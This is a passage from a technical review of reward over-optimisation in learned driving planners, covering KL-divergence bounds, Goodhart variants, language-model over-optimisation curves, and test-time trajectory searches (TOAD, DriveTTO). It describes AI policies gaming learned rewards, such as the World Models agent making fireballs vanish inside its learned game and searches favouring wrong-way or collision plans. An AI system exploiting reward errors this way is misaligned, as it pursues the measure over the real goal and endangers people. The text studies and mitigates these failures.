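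If the true reward and the model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, a plan whose learned score is 0.2 above the mean has a true reward only 0.1 above the mean, on average. It is still a better choice, on average, than a plan with a lower score. Errors like these make selection less effective, but they can't by themselves cause over-optimisation.

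The model's error on a driving plan depends on the plan's quality, because the rule score and the model's predicted score both lie between 0 and 1. The model can only overrate a plan with a rule score of 0 and only underrate one with a rule score of 1. The largest overestimates are therefore always for bad plans, such as those that lead to a collision the model failed to predict.

### How training moves a policy towards the errors

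Reinforcement learning repeats this selection on the plans of each updated policy, so it moves the policy much further from the reference policy than a single selection would. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the reference policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas choosing the best of $n$ samples raises it only with the logarithm of $n$. The effect on the policy depends on the kind of error in the learned reward.

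Random errors are unrelated to anything the policy can recognise. They mostly cancel out over many scenes, as they probably did in *DriveReward*, so they slow training more than they misdirect it.

Systematic errors, such as a tendency to miss dark parked cars, don't cancel out. Developers can find them before training by comparing learned scores with rule scores on the policy's own proposals.

That test can't find errors that appear only after the policy has changed. If the reward model's training data contains few plans that take a bend fast, its scores for such plans are extrapolations and may be too high or too low. Training then makes the policy propose fewer of the plans scored too low and more of those scored too high. A fixed reward model like IRL-VLA's never gets rule scores for these plans, so the error remains.

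High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a learned model's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a learned simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against policies that search for its errors.

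The same arithmetic applies to a reward model. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's plans are collisions that the model fails to predict. Each has a rule score of 0 and a learned score of 0.95, and the model scores all the remaining plans correctly. The average error is 0.0095. If training raises the share of these collision plans to 50%, the average error becomes 0.475, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

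### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Keeping the policy close to the reference policy limits how much the average error can grow. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, the error $e$ lies between −1 and 1. The average error under the new policy $\pi$ can therefore exceed the average under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by at most the total change in the probabilities of all trajectories:

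$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] \;\le\; \sum_\tau \big|\pi(\tau)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big| \;=\; 2\,\text{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of trajectories. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that TV is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. Substituting this gives

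$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same steps to bound the growth of a reward. The table compares this bound with the worst that can happen in the example with 1% undetected collisions:

| KL divergence | Bound on growth in average error | Largest possible share of undetected collisions | Average error at that share |
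|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 22% | 0.21 |
| 1.6 | 1.8 | 50% | 0.48 |

The bound is still informative at a KL divergence of 0.02, but almost uninformative at 0.5, because the average error can never exceed 1 anyway. A diffusion policy can reach 0.5 quickly. By the single-step formula given earlier, moving one coordinate of one waypoint by one standard deviation of the policy's random draws, at a single denoising step, produces a KL divergence of 0.5.

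The bound holds for any distribution of errors under the reference policy, as long as the errors stay between −1 and 1. A head trained with squared error, such as IRL-VLA's for progress, can violate this condition by outputting values outside 0 to 1 unless developers clip it. The bound covers only the growth in average error from the reference policy to the new one. A reward model that already overrates the reference policy's plans by 0.3 on average could overrate the new policy's plans by 0.5 at a KL divergence of 0.02. Measuring the starting error requires annotated scenes.

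A stronger assumption gives a tighter bound. If errors under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error can grow by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. For normal errors, this bound is close to the actual increase caused by selection. Choosing the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for 4 candidates and 3.17 for 64. The bound on overrating is then $1.13s$ for 4 candidates and $2.52s$ for 64, compared with the actual $1.03s$ and $2.3s$.

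The standard deviation of the errors is not a valid choice for $\sigma$ in general. In the collision example, errors are so rare that their standard deviation is only 0.09. Using it as $\sigma$ would give a limit of 0.09 on the growth of the average error at a KL divergence of 0.5, but the table shows that the average error can grow by 0.20. The smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 0.31. A driving reward model is likely to make rare, large errors like these, since most plans are easy to grade and a missed obstacle can change the score from 0 to nearly 1.

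If a reward has no upper bound, limiting KL divergence may guarantee nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A policy can then raise its average reward by any amount, with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement, by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated output. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty improves outcomes. The language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed.

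*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that whether optimising a measure too far is useless for the real goal or harmful to it depends on the tails. Scores between 0 and 1 rule out the unlimited case, but a policy can still crash in 22% of scenes at a KL divergence of 0.5, as in the table.

### An agent that exploited its model of a game

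*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known early example of a policy exploiting a learned model. The task is a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Two networks learned from recordings of 10,000 games played at random. The first learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and the second learned to predict the next compressed image and whether the player would die. The agent was a tiny controller with 1,088 parameters, and it trained entirely inside the game that the second network predicted.

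In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some runs. When a fireball did start to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the predictions. A setting called temperature controls how much. They trained an agent at each temperature and then tested it in the real game:

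| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents got nearly perfect scores inside the model but did no better than random play in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent scored lower inside the model than in the real game, where it easily solved the task. At a temperature that made the model too random, the agent learned less. Scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 at the best setting.

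The extinguished fireballs are better evidence that optimisation finds errors than the gap at temperature 0.10, because the fireball error helped only an agent that moved in a particular way. The gap is often the most striking number, but according to Ha and Schmidhuber, the monsters at that temperature never fired whatever the agent did, so even an untrained agent would have survived. This systematic error affected every policy, as it would in a driving world model where obstacles vanish.

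Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent found such errors easily. The agent reached situations unlike those in the random games, where the model's predictions were unreliable. It also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which gave it information about the model that no player of the real game would have.

### Over-optimisation curves from language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true score changes as optimisation continues. They worked with language models, where the true score would normally be a human judgement. Because collecting so many judgements would be expensive, they instead used the output of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the larger model's comparisons between pairs of answers. In driving, the gold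 score corresponds to the rule score and a smaller model's score to the learned score.

They raised the learned score in two ways, by choosing the best of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

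The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later decline, and each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

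Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to zero KL divergence, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

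Later work has supported the general shape and clarified parts of it:

- Mroueh proved that growth in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ is an upper limit for sub-Gaussian rewards, so a better algorithm can't exceed it.
- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve.
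- *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) showed that the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-$n$, which Gao and colleagues used for their horizontal axis, can be far from the exact value.

The main revision concerns training data, for which Gao and colleagues had no clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

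$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; D_{\text{KL}})}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once the KL divergence exceeds about $\ln M$, the data can't support any further gain. More data raises this ceiling very slowly, by roughly 40% for 500 times as many comparisons.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. For the larger models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was significantly better. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy.

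This theory explains why a policy's true score rises and levels off better than it explains why the score then falls. It assumes that the reward model scores each answer at its expected quality, given the data. If a policy were optimised against such a model, its true score would level off but not fall. The measured decline must therefore come from reward models that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers.

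IRL-VLA and DreamerAD report no comparable curves for driving. The language-model coefficients don't apply to driving because its reward models learn from absolute grades between 0 and 1 instead of comparisons, and a collision can reduce the whole score to zero. The closest equivalent for driving is a direct search for trajectories with the highest learned score.

### Four ways a measure fails as a target

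The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind it. The driving examples here are illustrations:

| Variant | How the measure fails | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | Among several plans that pass close to a kerb, the top-rated one is often the one whose clearance the model overestimates |
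| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship breaks down | Faster plans scored better at the moderate speeds in the training data, so the model gives even higher scores to plans too fast for the bend |
| Causal | The score and the goal are correlated, but changing one doesn't change the other | Keeping speed goes with a clear road in the logs but doesn't clear the road, the causal confusion described earlier |
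| Adversarial | Someone with different goals takes advantage of the measure | A company that needs a minimum learned score for approval tries many policies and submits one that the model overrates |

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two cases. In the first, the model is too simple, or has too little data, to capture a relationship that holds everywhere, as with the bend. In the second, the relationship itself changes. On gentle curves, NAVSIM's simulated car follows the planned path closely, so a reward model can grade the plan as if it were the path. In an abrupt swerve, the car can't follow the plan closely, so the model grades a path the car doesn't take.

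*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Statistical methods can correct regressional error because its size is predictable from familiar cases, but extremal error is harder to anticipate. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves similarly, attributing the gold score's slower rise relative to the learned score to regressional error, and most of its later decline to extremal error.

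In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the fireball trick that Ha and Schmidhuber call "adversarial" is closer to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The controller had no goals of its own, and only optimised the reward it received, which led it into situations that the model predicted badly. The same is true of today's driving policies when they exploit a reward model.

### Why the true score can rise and then fall

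*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in the same space. A policy's average reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

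The true reward and the learned reward point in somewhat different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the learned reward's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the point reaches a face of the polytope, where some frequency is zero and can't fall further. The optimisation then continues along that face, in a new direction that may lower the true reward.

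Consider a policy that can do three things when it comes up behind a bus:

| Action | Average rule score | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Brake late and hard | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follow at a safe distance | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overtake | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The reward model is right about the first two actions but misses much of the oncoming traffic when the car overtakes. The possible policies form a triangle with one action at each corner. If the policy starts in the middle, choosing each action a third of the time, and always moves in the direction that raises the learned score fastest, it goes through these stages:

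| Stage | Brake late | Follow | Overtake | Learned score | Rule score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Late braking reaches zero | 0% | 46% | 54% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

At first, overtaking and following both replace late braking, which raises both scores. Once late braking is gone, the learned score can rise only if overtaking replaces following, which lowers the rule score. The reward model's errors are the same throughout, but the policy has run out of changes that raise both scores.

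Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this pattern is in small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems, using randomly generated pairs of true and learned rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and more often when the angle between the two rewards was large. They also derived a rule for stopping optimisation before the fall. The rule requires an upper limit on that angle. It prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure does not estimate how often the pattern occurs in driving, where the errors are not random and nobody has measured the angle between a learned score and its scoring rule.

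## What happens when a search maximises a learned driving score

Over-optimisation is hard to isolate during reinforcement learning because the policy, its proposals and the influence of the imitation loss all change together. A search at driving time isolates it better. The policy and the learned scorer stay frozen while an algorithm searches for the trajectory with the highest learned score in each scene, and researchers control how extensively it searches. On annotated scenes, the rule-based scoring program can then grade the chosen trajectory. If the rule-based score falls, the cause must lie in the search and the learned scorer, since nothing else has changed.

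Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) ran such a search at Valeo.ai in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Their method, TOAD, improves existing planners without retraining them, but they also found that some reasonably good scorers fail badly when a search maximises their scores.

### How TOAD searches

TOAD starts from the trajectory that a planner has already chosen and converts it into controls: an acceleration and a yaw rate (how fast the car turns) for each of the eight half-second steps. A simple vehicle model turns any such set of 16 numbers back into a smooth, drivable path, whereas random changes to the positions themselves would give jagged ones. The search uses the cross-entropy method, a standard way to optimise without gradients:

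1. Draw 64 sets of controls from a normal distribution centred on the planner's choice. Its spread is half that of the planner's own proposals, with a small minimum, so the search ranges more widely where the proposals disagree.
2. Turn each set into a trajectory and calculate its objective.
3. Keep the eight best sets, and fit a new normal distribution to them.
4. Repeat with the new distribution. Five rounds are the default, or 100 for planners that choose from a large fixed vocabulary.

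The objective is the learned score minus two penalties:

$$J(u) = \hat R(\tau(u)) - 0.5\,\lVert u-u_{\text{base}}\rVert^2 - 0.05\,C_{\text{comfort}}(u)$$

Here $u$ is the set of controls, $\tau(u)$ the resulting trajectory, and $u_{\text{base}}$ the controls the planner chose. The first penalty, the anchor, keeps the search near $u_{\text{base}}$, where Xu and colleagues expect the scorer to be more reliable. Accelerating 0.2 m/s² harder at all eight steps moves the end point 1.6 metres forward and incurs a penalty of 0.16, which is large if the learned score runs from 0 to 1. The comfort penalty grows when acceleration, jerk or turning exceeds fixed limits, and is computed directly from the controls without a network.

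Finally, TOAD compares the trajectory at the centre of the last distribution with the planner's original choice. The car follows whichever has the higher learned score after the comfort penalty, with no anchor penalty applied. The final plan therefore can't score lower than the original by this measure, but its rule score may be lower.

### The same search with three scorers

TOAD's usual scorer comes from DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*. With this scorer, the search improved all seven planners that Xu and colleagues tried on NAVSIM version 1 and all six on version 2. DrivoR itself rose from 54.6 to 56.3 EPDMS on navhard, just short of PDM-Closed's 56.6. The average over five random seeds was 56.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so sampling luck doesn't explain the gain.

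Xu and colleagues then swapped the scorer. The GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 scorers both come from strong planners that choose from a fixed vocabulary. The table gives EPDMS on navhard for proposals from three planners. "Re-ranks" means the scorer only picks among the planner's existing proposals.

| | iPad's proposals | Hydra-MDP's proposals | DrivoR's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own choice | 34.7 | 40.9 | 54.6 |
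| GTRS-A re-ranks | 34.5 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Search with GTRS-A | 23.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 re-ranks | 30.3 | 9.5 | 39.0 |
| Search with SparseDriveV2 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 40.1 |
| DrivoR re-ranks | 45.6 | 37.3 | 54.6 |
| Search with DrivoR | 49.8 | 49.7 | 56.3 |

GTRS-A shows the clearest damage from searching. Its search did worse than its re-ranking for all three planners, and on DrivoR's proposals it lowered the score by another 13.5 points. GTRS-A's ordinary results show no sign of this problem. When it plans by choosing from its own vocabulary, it scores 45.4, well ahead of iPad and Hydra-MDP.

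SparseDriveV2 fails differently. DrivoR's score fell from 54.6 to 40.1, mostly because the scorer misjudges another planner's proposals from the outset. The drop looks like over-optimisation if one sees only the start and end scores, but re-ranking alone had lowered the score to 39.0, and the search then raised it slightly. The search also beat re-ranking for the other two planners. It probably did less harm because the anchor keeps it near the planner's choice, while re-ranking can pick any proposal in the set.

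The last two rows also show that not all of TOAD's gains come from its search. iPad gained 15 points, 11 from a better scorer and 4 from the search. Re-ranking Hydra-MDP's proposals with DrivoR's scorer lowered the result, but searching with that scorer raised it by 9 points. Smoothing each plan with the vehicle model, without any search, gained iPad 0.3 points and made the other two planners slightly worse, so the search's gains come from new trajectories.

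### Why two of the scorers fail

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to fixed vocabularies of trajectories. A scorer trained only on the same few thousand trajectories could give any score to those in between. This is a hypothesis, since the three scorers differ in more than their training trajectories.

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTRS-A, which trained on the same 8,192 trajectories in every scene. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a much denser vocabulary, built by clustering human driving into 1,024 paths and 256 speed profiles. Any path can go with any profile, which makes 262,144 trajectories. The scorer first grades paths and profiles separately, discards most of them, and then scores only combinations of the best. This may be why it did so badly on Hydra-MDP's proposals, which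 include thousands of trajectories that the first step would normally have removed.

Denser vocabularies help a planner that only selects from them. When Sun and colleagues enlarged Hydra-MDP's vocabulary from 1,024 to 16,384 trajectories, its one-stage EPDMS rose steadily from 85.0 to 87.4. But SparseDriveV2 has by far the densest vocabulary here and was still a poor search objective, so density alone is evidently not enough. One reason, according to Li and colleagues' work on designed training samples, is that a vocabulary that ignores the scene has entries near that scene's boundary between passing and failing only by chance, and most of the extra entries are irrelevant.

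DrivoR's scorer learned from new trajectories that a network generated for each scene. Imitation training corrects only the trajectory closest to the human's path, which leaves the others free to vary. The scorer receives each finished trajectory as plain coordinates, without the internal features that produced it, and its errors don't feed back into the generator. Because of this separation, it can also grade a trajectory from any source. The scorer in *iPad* (2025) instead grades a proposal using features that the planner built while generating it, features that a trajectory found by an outside search lacks.

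A scorer trained on a fixed vocabulary can still be useful on other trajectories, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. GTRS-Dense, a model related to GTRS-A, was trained on 16,384 fixed trajectories. When it chose among 100 proposals from a diffusion model that it had never seen in training, it reached 36.7 EPDMS, against 25.6 for a random choice. Choosing from a given set is an easier test than a search, though, because nothing steers the set towards the scorer's mistakes.

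Training data is another possible cause. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DrivoR model for NAVSIM version 2 was trained on 85,000 real scenes plus 134,000 from SimScale, a dataset with images rendered from positions off the human's path. GTRS-A was trained only on real images, while the second stage of navhard uses rendered ones. That could account for much of the difference in overall score. It explains less well why GTRS-A re-ranks iPad's proposals without loss but drops 11 points when it searches, since the images are the same in both cases. Settling the matter would require training one network twice on the same scenes, once with a fixed vocabulary and once with freely generated trajectories, and running the search on both versions.

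### More rounds, a weaker anchor, and the scenes that get worse

Even with DrivoR's scorer, more searching eventually lowers EPDMS. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of search rounds for iPad, EPDMS peaked after about five. This is the closest result in driving to the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. Part of the decline may have a simpler cause. The scorer doesn't predict extended comfort, so the search may be worsening it without lowering the predicted score. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, also found that TOAD's highest-scoring candidates drive against traffic more often, which PDMS does not penalise.

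The anchor matters about as much as the number of rounds. Without it, DrivoR lost 4.5 points and iPad lost 4.1. Raising the minimum spread of the yaw rate to at least four times its default, so that the search kept trying sharper turns, lowered their scores by 3.1 and 7.3 points respectively. Both changes moved the search further from the planner's proposals, so one would expect these losses if the scorer's errors grow with distance from those proposals. Other settings mattered less.

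These tests used a small validation set called warmup, which has eight groups of scenes and overlaps with navhard. Results on warmup are unreliable. When Rao and colleagues reproduced TOAD with DrivoR, the score rose from 54.6 to 55.6 on all of navhard but fell from 61.6 to 56.5 on warmup. The peak at exactly five rounds therefore means little, though the general pattern is plausible.

A higher average also hides many scenes that get worse. For DrivoR, Hydra-MDP and iPad, the search lowered the rule score in 18 to 28% of scenes on version 1 and 21 to 35% on version 2. Most of these losses are small dips in progress. Drops of more than 0.1 occurred in 2 to 4% of scenes on version 1, or very roughly 250 to 500 of the 12,146, and in 5 to 17% on version 2. Xu and colleagues sort the severe ones into three types:

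- The car leaves the road while moving sideways near hard edges, such as in a narrow corridor. This is the main type on version 2.
- It gets too close to another vehicle, or hits it, when following closely or meeting crossing traffic. This is the main type on version 1, and it also occurs in blurry rendered scenes.
- It gives up progress in dense, slow traffic.

The rule score changes most abruptly for the first two types. Rao and colleagues mapped the score in one stopping scene by shifting the plan's end point in small steps. The good region was only 30 centimetres wide, and at its edge a sideways shift of 5 centimetres took the PDMS from 100 to 0. If a scorer blurs this edge even slightly, the search can choose a plan that lies just outside the good region.

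TOAD improved DrivoR's closed-loop driving score in HUGSIM on three of the four datasets. The score rose from 39.7 to 49.9 on scenes from nuScenes and by smaller amounts on two other datasets, but fell from 44.2 to 42.8 on scenes from Waymo. The car usually covered less of its route, which means that much of the improvement came from driving more cautiously.

### Asking a second scorer

Xu and colleagues also tried to make the two weak scorers safe to search with. They stopped the search when the confidence of its best candidates fell below 80% of the starting value, and accepted the new trajectory only if the planner's own scorer also rated it higher. For DrivoR's proposals, these two rules raised the result from 24.7 to 54.2 with GTRS-A and from 40.1 to 54.8 with SparseDriveV2.

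That is a large recovery, but DrivoR scores 54.6 without any search, so the safeguards prevented the search from doing damage but left it with essentially no benefit. The second opinion here comes from DrivoR's scorer, which is the one that works, and a veto that rejected nearly every change would produce the same numbers.

*DriveTTO* builds the whole search around such comparisons. It keeps a current plan and repeatedly proposes replacements. Some end in slightly different places, some blend the current plan with other proposals, and some alter the acceleration and yaw rate by small amounts. For its later steps it uses two frozen scorers, from DrivoR and from another planner called ChainFlow-VLA. A candidate $c$ can replace the current plan $b$ only if both predict an improvement:

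$$\min\big(\hat R_1(c)-\hat R_1(b),\ \hat R_2(c)-\hat R_2(b)\big) > 0$$

Suppose a proposed plan would hit a parked car. If one scorer misses the car and predicts a gain of 0.15, but the other detects it and predicts a loss of 0.80, the planner keeps its current plan. If both scorers miss the car, the planner switches to the plan that hits it. Each scorer evaluates the two plans within the same set of trajectories, because a plan's score can depend on the other trajectories in the set.

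An experiment by Rao and colleagues shows why a second scorer is needed. They took 64 proposals per scene from each of six planners and added 960 variations. For every planner, the PDMS of the best available plan rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but the PDMS of the plan that DrivoR's scorer picked fell by 1.5 to 1.9 points. This is the selection effect from the previous section, measured on real driving scenes with the same scorer that made TOAD work. DrivoR's scorer is evidently not reliable on arbitrary nearby trajectories, and TOAD's results are partly due to its anchor.

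Requiring agreement from ChainFlow-VLA's scorer raised the result by 1.5 to 2.3 points, roughly cancelling the loss. With both scorers in use, adding the extra candidates to the original 64 changed the result by only −0.2 to +0.4 points. The larger set contained better plans, but selecting with both scorers together mostly missed them.

The full method starts from ChainFlow-VLA's plans. On navtest, 198 of these have a PDMS of zero, all because of a collision or a road departure. The table compares versions of DriveTTO with a plain cross-entropy search that uses the same two scorers. The counts are averages over three runs, except for the large losses.

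| Method | PDMS | Zero scores repaired | New zero scores | Scenes that lose over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainFlow-VLA alone | 94.88 | – | – | – |
| Plain cross-entropy search | 95.10 | 17 | 1 | 11 |
| DriveTTO | 95.51 | 102 | 41 | 118 |
| Extra check early in the search | 95.39 | 52 | 16 | 52 |
| Extra check at the end only | 95.06 | 11 | 3 | 21 |

DriveTTO repairs about half of the failures and creates 41 new ones. In the 118 scenes with large losses, the average score fell from 92 to 41. One cause is that the early steps rely on one scorer at a time. If that scorer accepts a bad plan, later candidates only have to beat that plan. An extra check by both scorers at that point removed more than half of the large losses, but also half of the repairs. The scores don't seem to separate many of the good changes from the bad ones, so stricter acceptance improves safety mostly by allowing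 fewer changes.

On navhard, DriveTTO scored 57.1, slightly above TOAD's 56.3 and PDM-Closed's 56.6. In HUGSIM, it raised the driving score from 34.0 to 38.1 when both systems always received the command to go straight. Rao and colleagues chose some settings using the scenes they report on, so these gains may be slightly overstated. Including image processing, the search takes a median of 1.3 seconds on navtest, far too long for a car that replans every half second. HUGSIM pauses while the planner runs, so the delay doesn't affect the driving score there.

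### From search to training

A search can exploit any error in the learned score, including one caused by an odd shadow in a single image. In training, such random errors mostly cancel out, as they probably did in *DriveReward*. A scorer that fails under search may therefore still be good enough to train on.

Consistent errors are more dangerous in training than in search. TOAD starts from the same planner in every scene, stays near its proposal, and can fall back on it. A bad result affects one plan, and switching off the search removes it. In reinforcement learning, the error changes the policy's weights. If the reward model overrates cutting corners, each update makes corner-cutting a little more likely in all similar scenes, and the updated policy generates the next proposals. After thousands of updates, the policy can be much further from its starting point than TOAD's anchor allows.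 Good results from a short, anchored search are therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train on.

Training can also change a policy in ways unrelated to errors in a reward model. Zhu and colleagues tested four planners before and after reinforcement learning in 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. All four had trained on rewards built from the rule score. After training, all four did better when a controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM, but three did worse when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned. Qwen-Drive's PDMS rose by 0.14 with the controller and fell by 0.39 without it. TOAD's search improved DrivoR in both cases, by 0.07 and 0.09. The comfort and anchor penalties may have protected it, though Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

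The fixed-vocabulary hypothesis gives no clear prediction for IRL-VLA, because its reward model was trained partly on clusters of human driving, which resemble a fixed vocabulary, and partly on the half-finished trajectories of its own diffusion policy, which differ from scene to scene. Jiang and colleagues do not report a search that maximises this reward model's score.

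## Faults the reward model copies from its scoring rule

Even if a reward model predicted every rule score exactly, its scores would still contain the scoring rule's own error, $R(\tau)-U(\tau)$. A policy trained on those scores would learn whatever the rule gets wrong.

More labels or a better network can reduce a reward model's errors, but they can't fix faults in its scoring rule. A more accurate reward model may even do more harm, because it copies more of those faults. In *DriveReward*'s closed-loop test, for instance, comfort fell further with the true PDMS as the reward than with the learned reward.

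Zhu and colleagues looked for faults in the scoring rule itself. They measured behaviour that PDMS grades weakly or not at all, using published policies from before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD were trained on PDMS, and Qwen-Drive on a version with slightly different weights and an extra reward for staying near the human's path. Because these policies learned directly from the rule, they show what a policy would learn from a reward model that copied the rule perfectly.

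### Where PDMS stops responding

A plan $u$ gets its PDMS in four steps. A controller drives the simulated car along the plan ($T$), the program measures the resulting motion ($m$), converts the measurements into sub-scores ($h$), and combines these with the formula ($G$):

$$S(u) = G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

A difference between two plans can disappear at several of these steps. For a measured behaviour $D_k$ with sub-score $c_k = h_k(D_k)$, the score responds at the rate

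$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial D_k} = \frac{\partial G}{\partial c_k}\; h_k'(D_k)$$

The first factor is zero if the formula gives the term no weight, and the second is zero if the behaviour is well inside a pass-or-fail limit. If the controller smooths the difference away, $D_k$ hardly changes.

Driving direction is one omitted term. The program computes it for PDMS but gives it a weight of zero. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues paired trajectories along the centre of the route with copies shifted 1.75 or 3.5 metres to the side at the same speeds. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 navhard scenes, in which the copy drove against traffic but matched the original on everything that PDMS grades. The copies drove the wrong way for 8.80 metres on average, yet their mean PDMS differed from the originals' by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copies would score 0.80 lower if direction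 were a gate, but only 0.28 lower if it had a weight of 5, the same as progress.

Because of this omission, TOAD's search could favour plans that drive against traffic. On navhard, the true PDMS of its top candidate rose by 0.008 after one round, so anyone checking the result with the scoring program would have concluded that the search was working, even though the direction score fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

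Comfort makes up a sixth of the weighted average in PDMS, but its limits are so loose that it rarely affects the score. Plans failed the comfort test in only 410 of 291,504 gradings (0.14%). One of the test's six checks can never fail, because the vehicle model always outputs zero lateral acceleration. On navhard, plans from both versions of DiffusionDrive and the human drivers' paths reached only about a third of the limit on average, even on the check they came closest to failing.

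Many quite different plans can tie for the best score. DiffusionDriveV2 produces 800 candidates per scene, and in 274 of the 450 navhard scenes more than one candidate gets the highest PDMS, with about 147 tied on average. Some of the tied plans are nearly straight and others zigzag. A reward model that predicted PDMS perfectly would give a policy no reason to prefer the straight ones.

The harm from loose limits can be small. After reinforcement learning, the peak longitudinal jerk of Plan-R1, a planner for the nuPlan simulator, rose from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in reactive traffic, while its comfort score barely changed. Both values are well below NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so passengers might not notice the difference.

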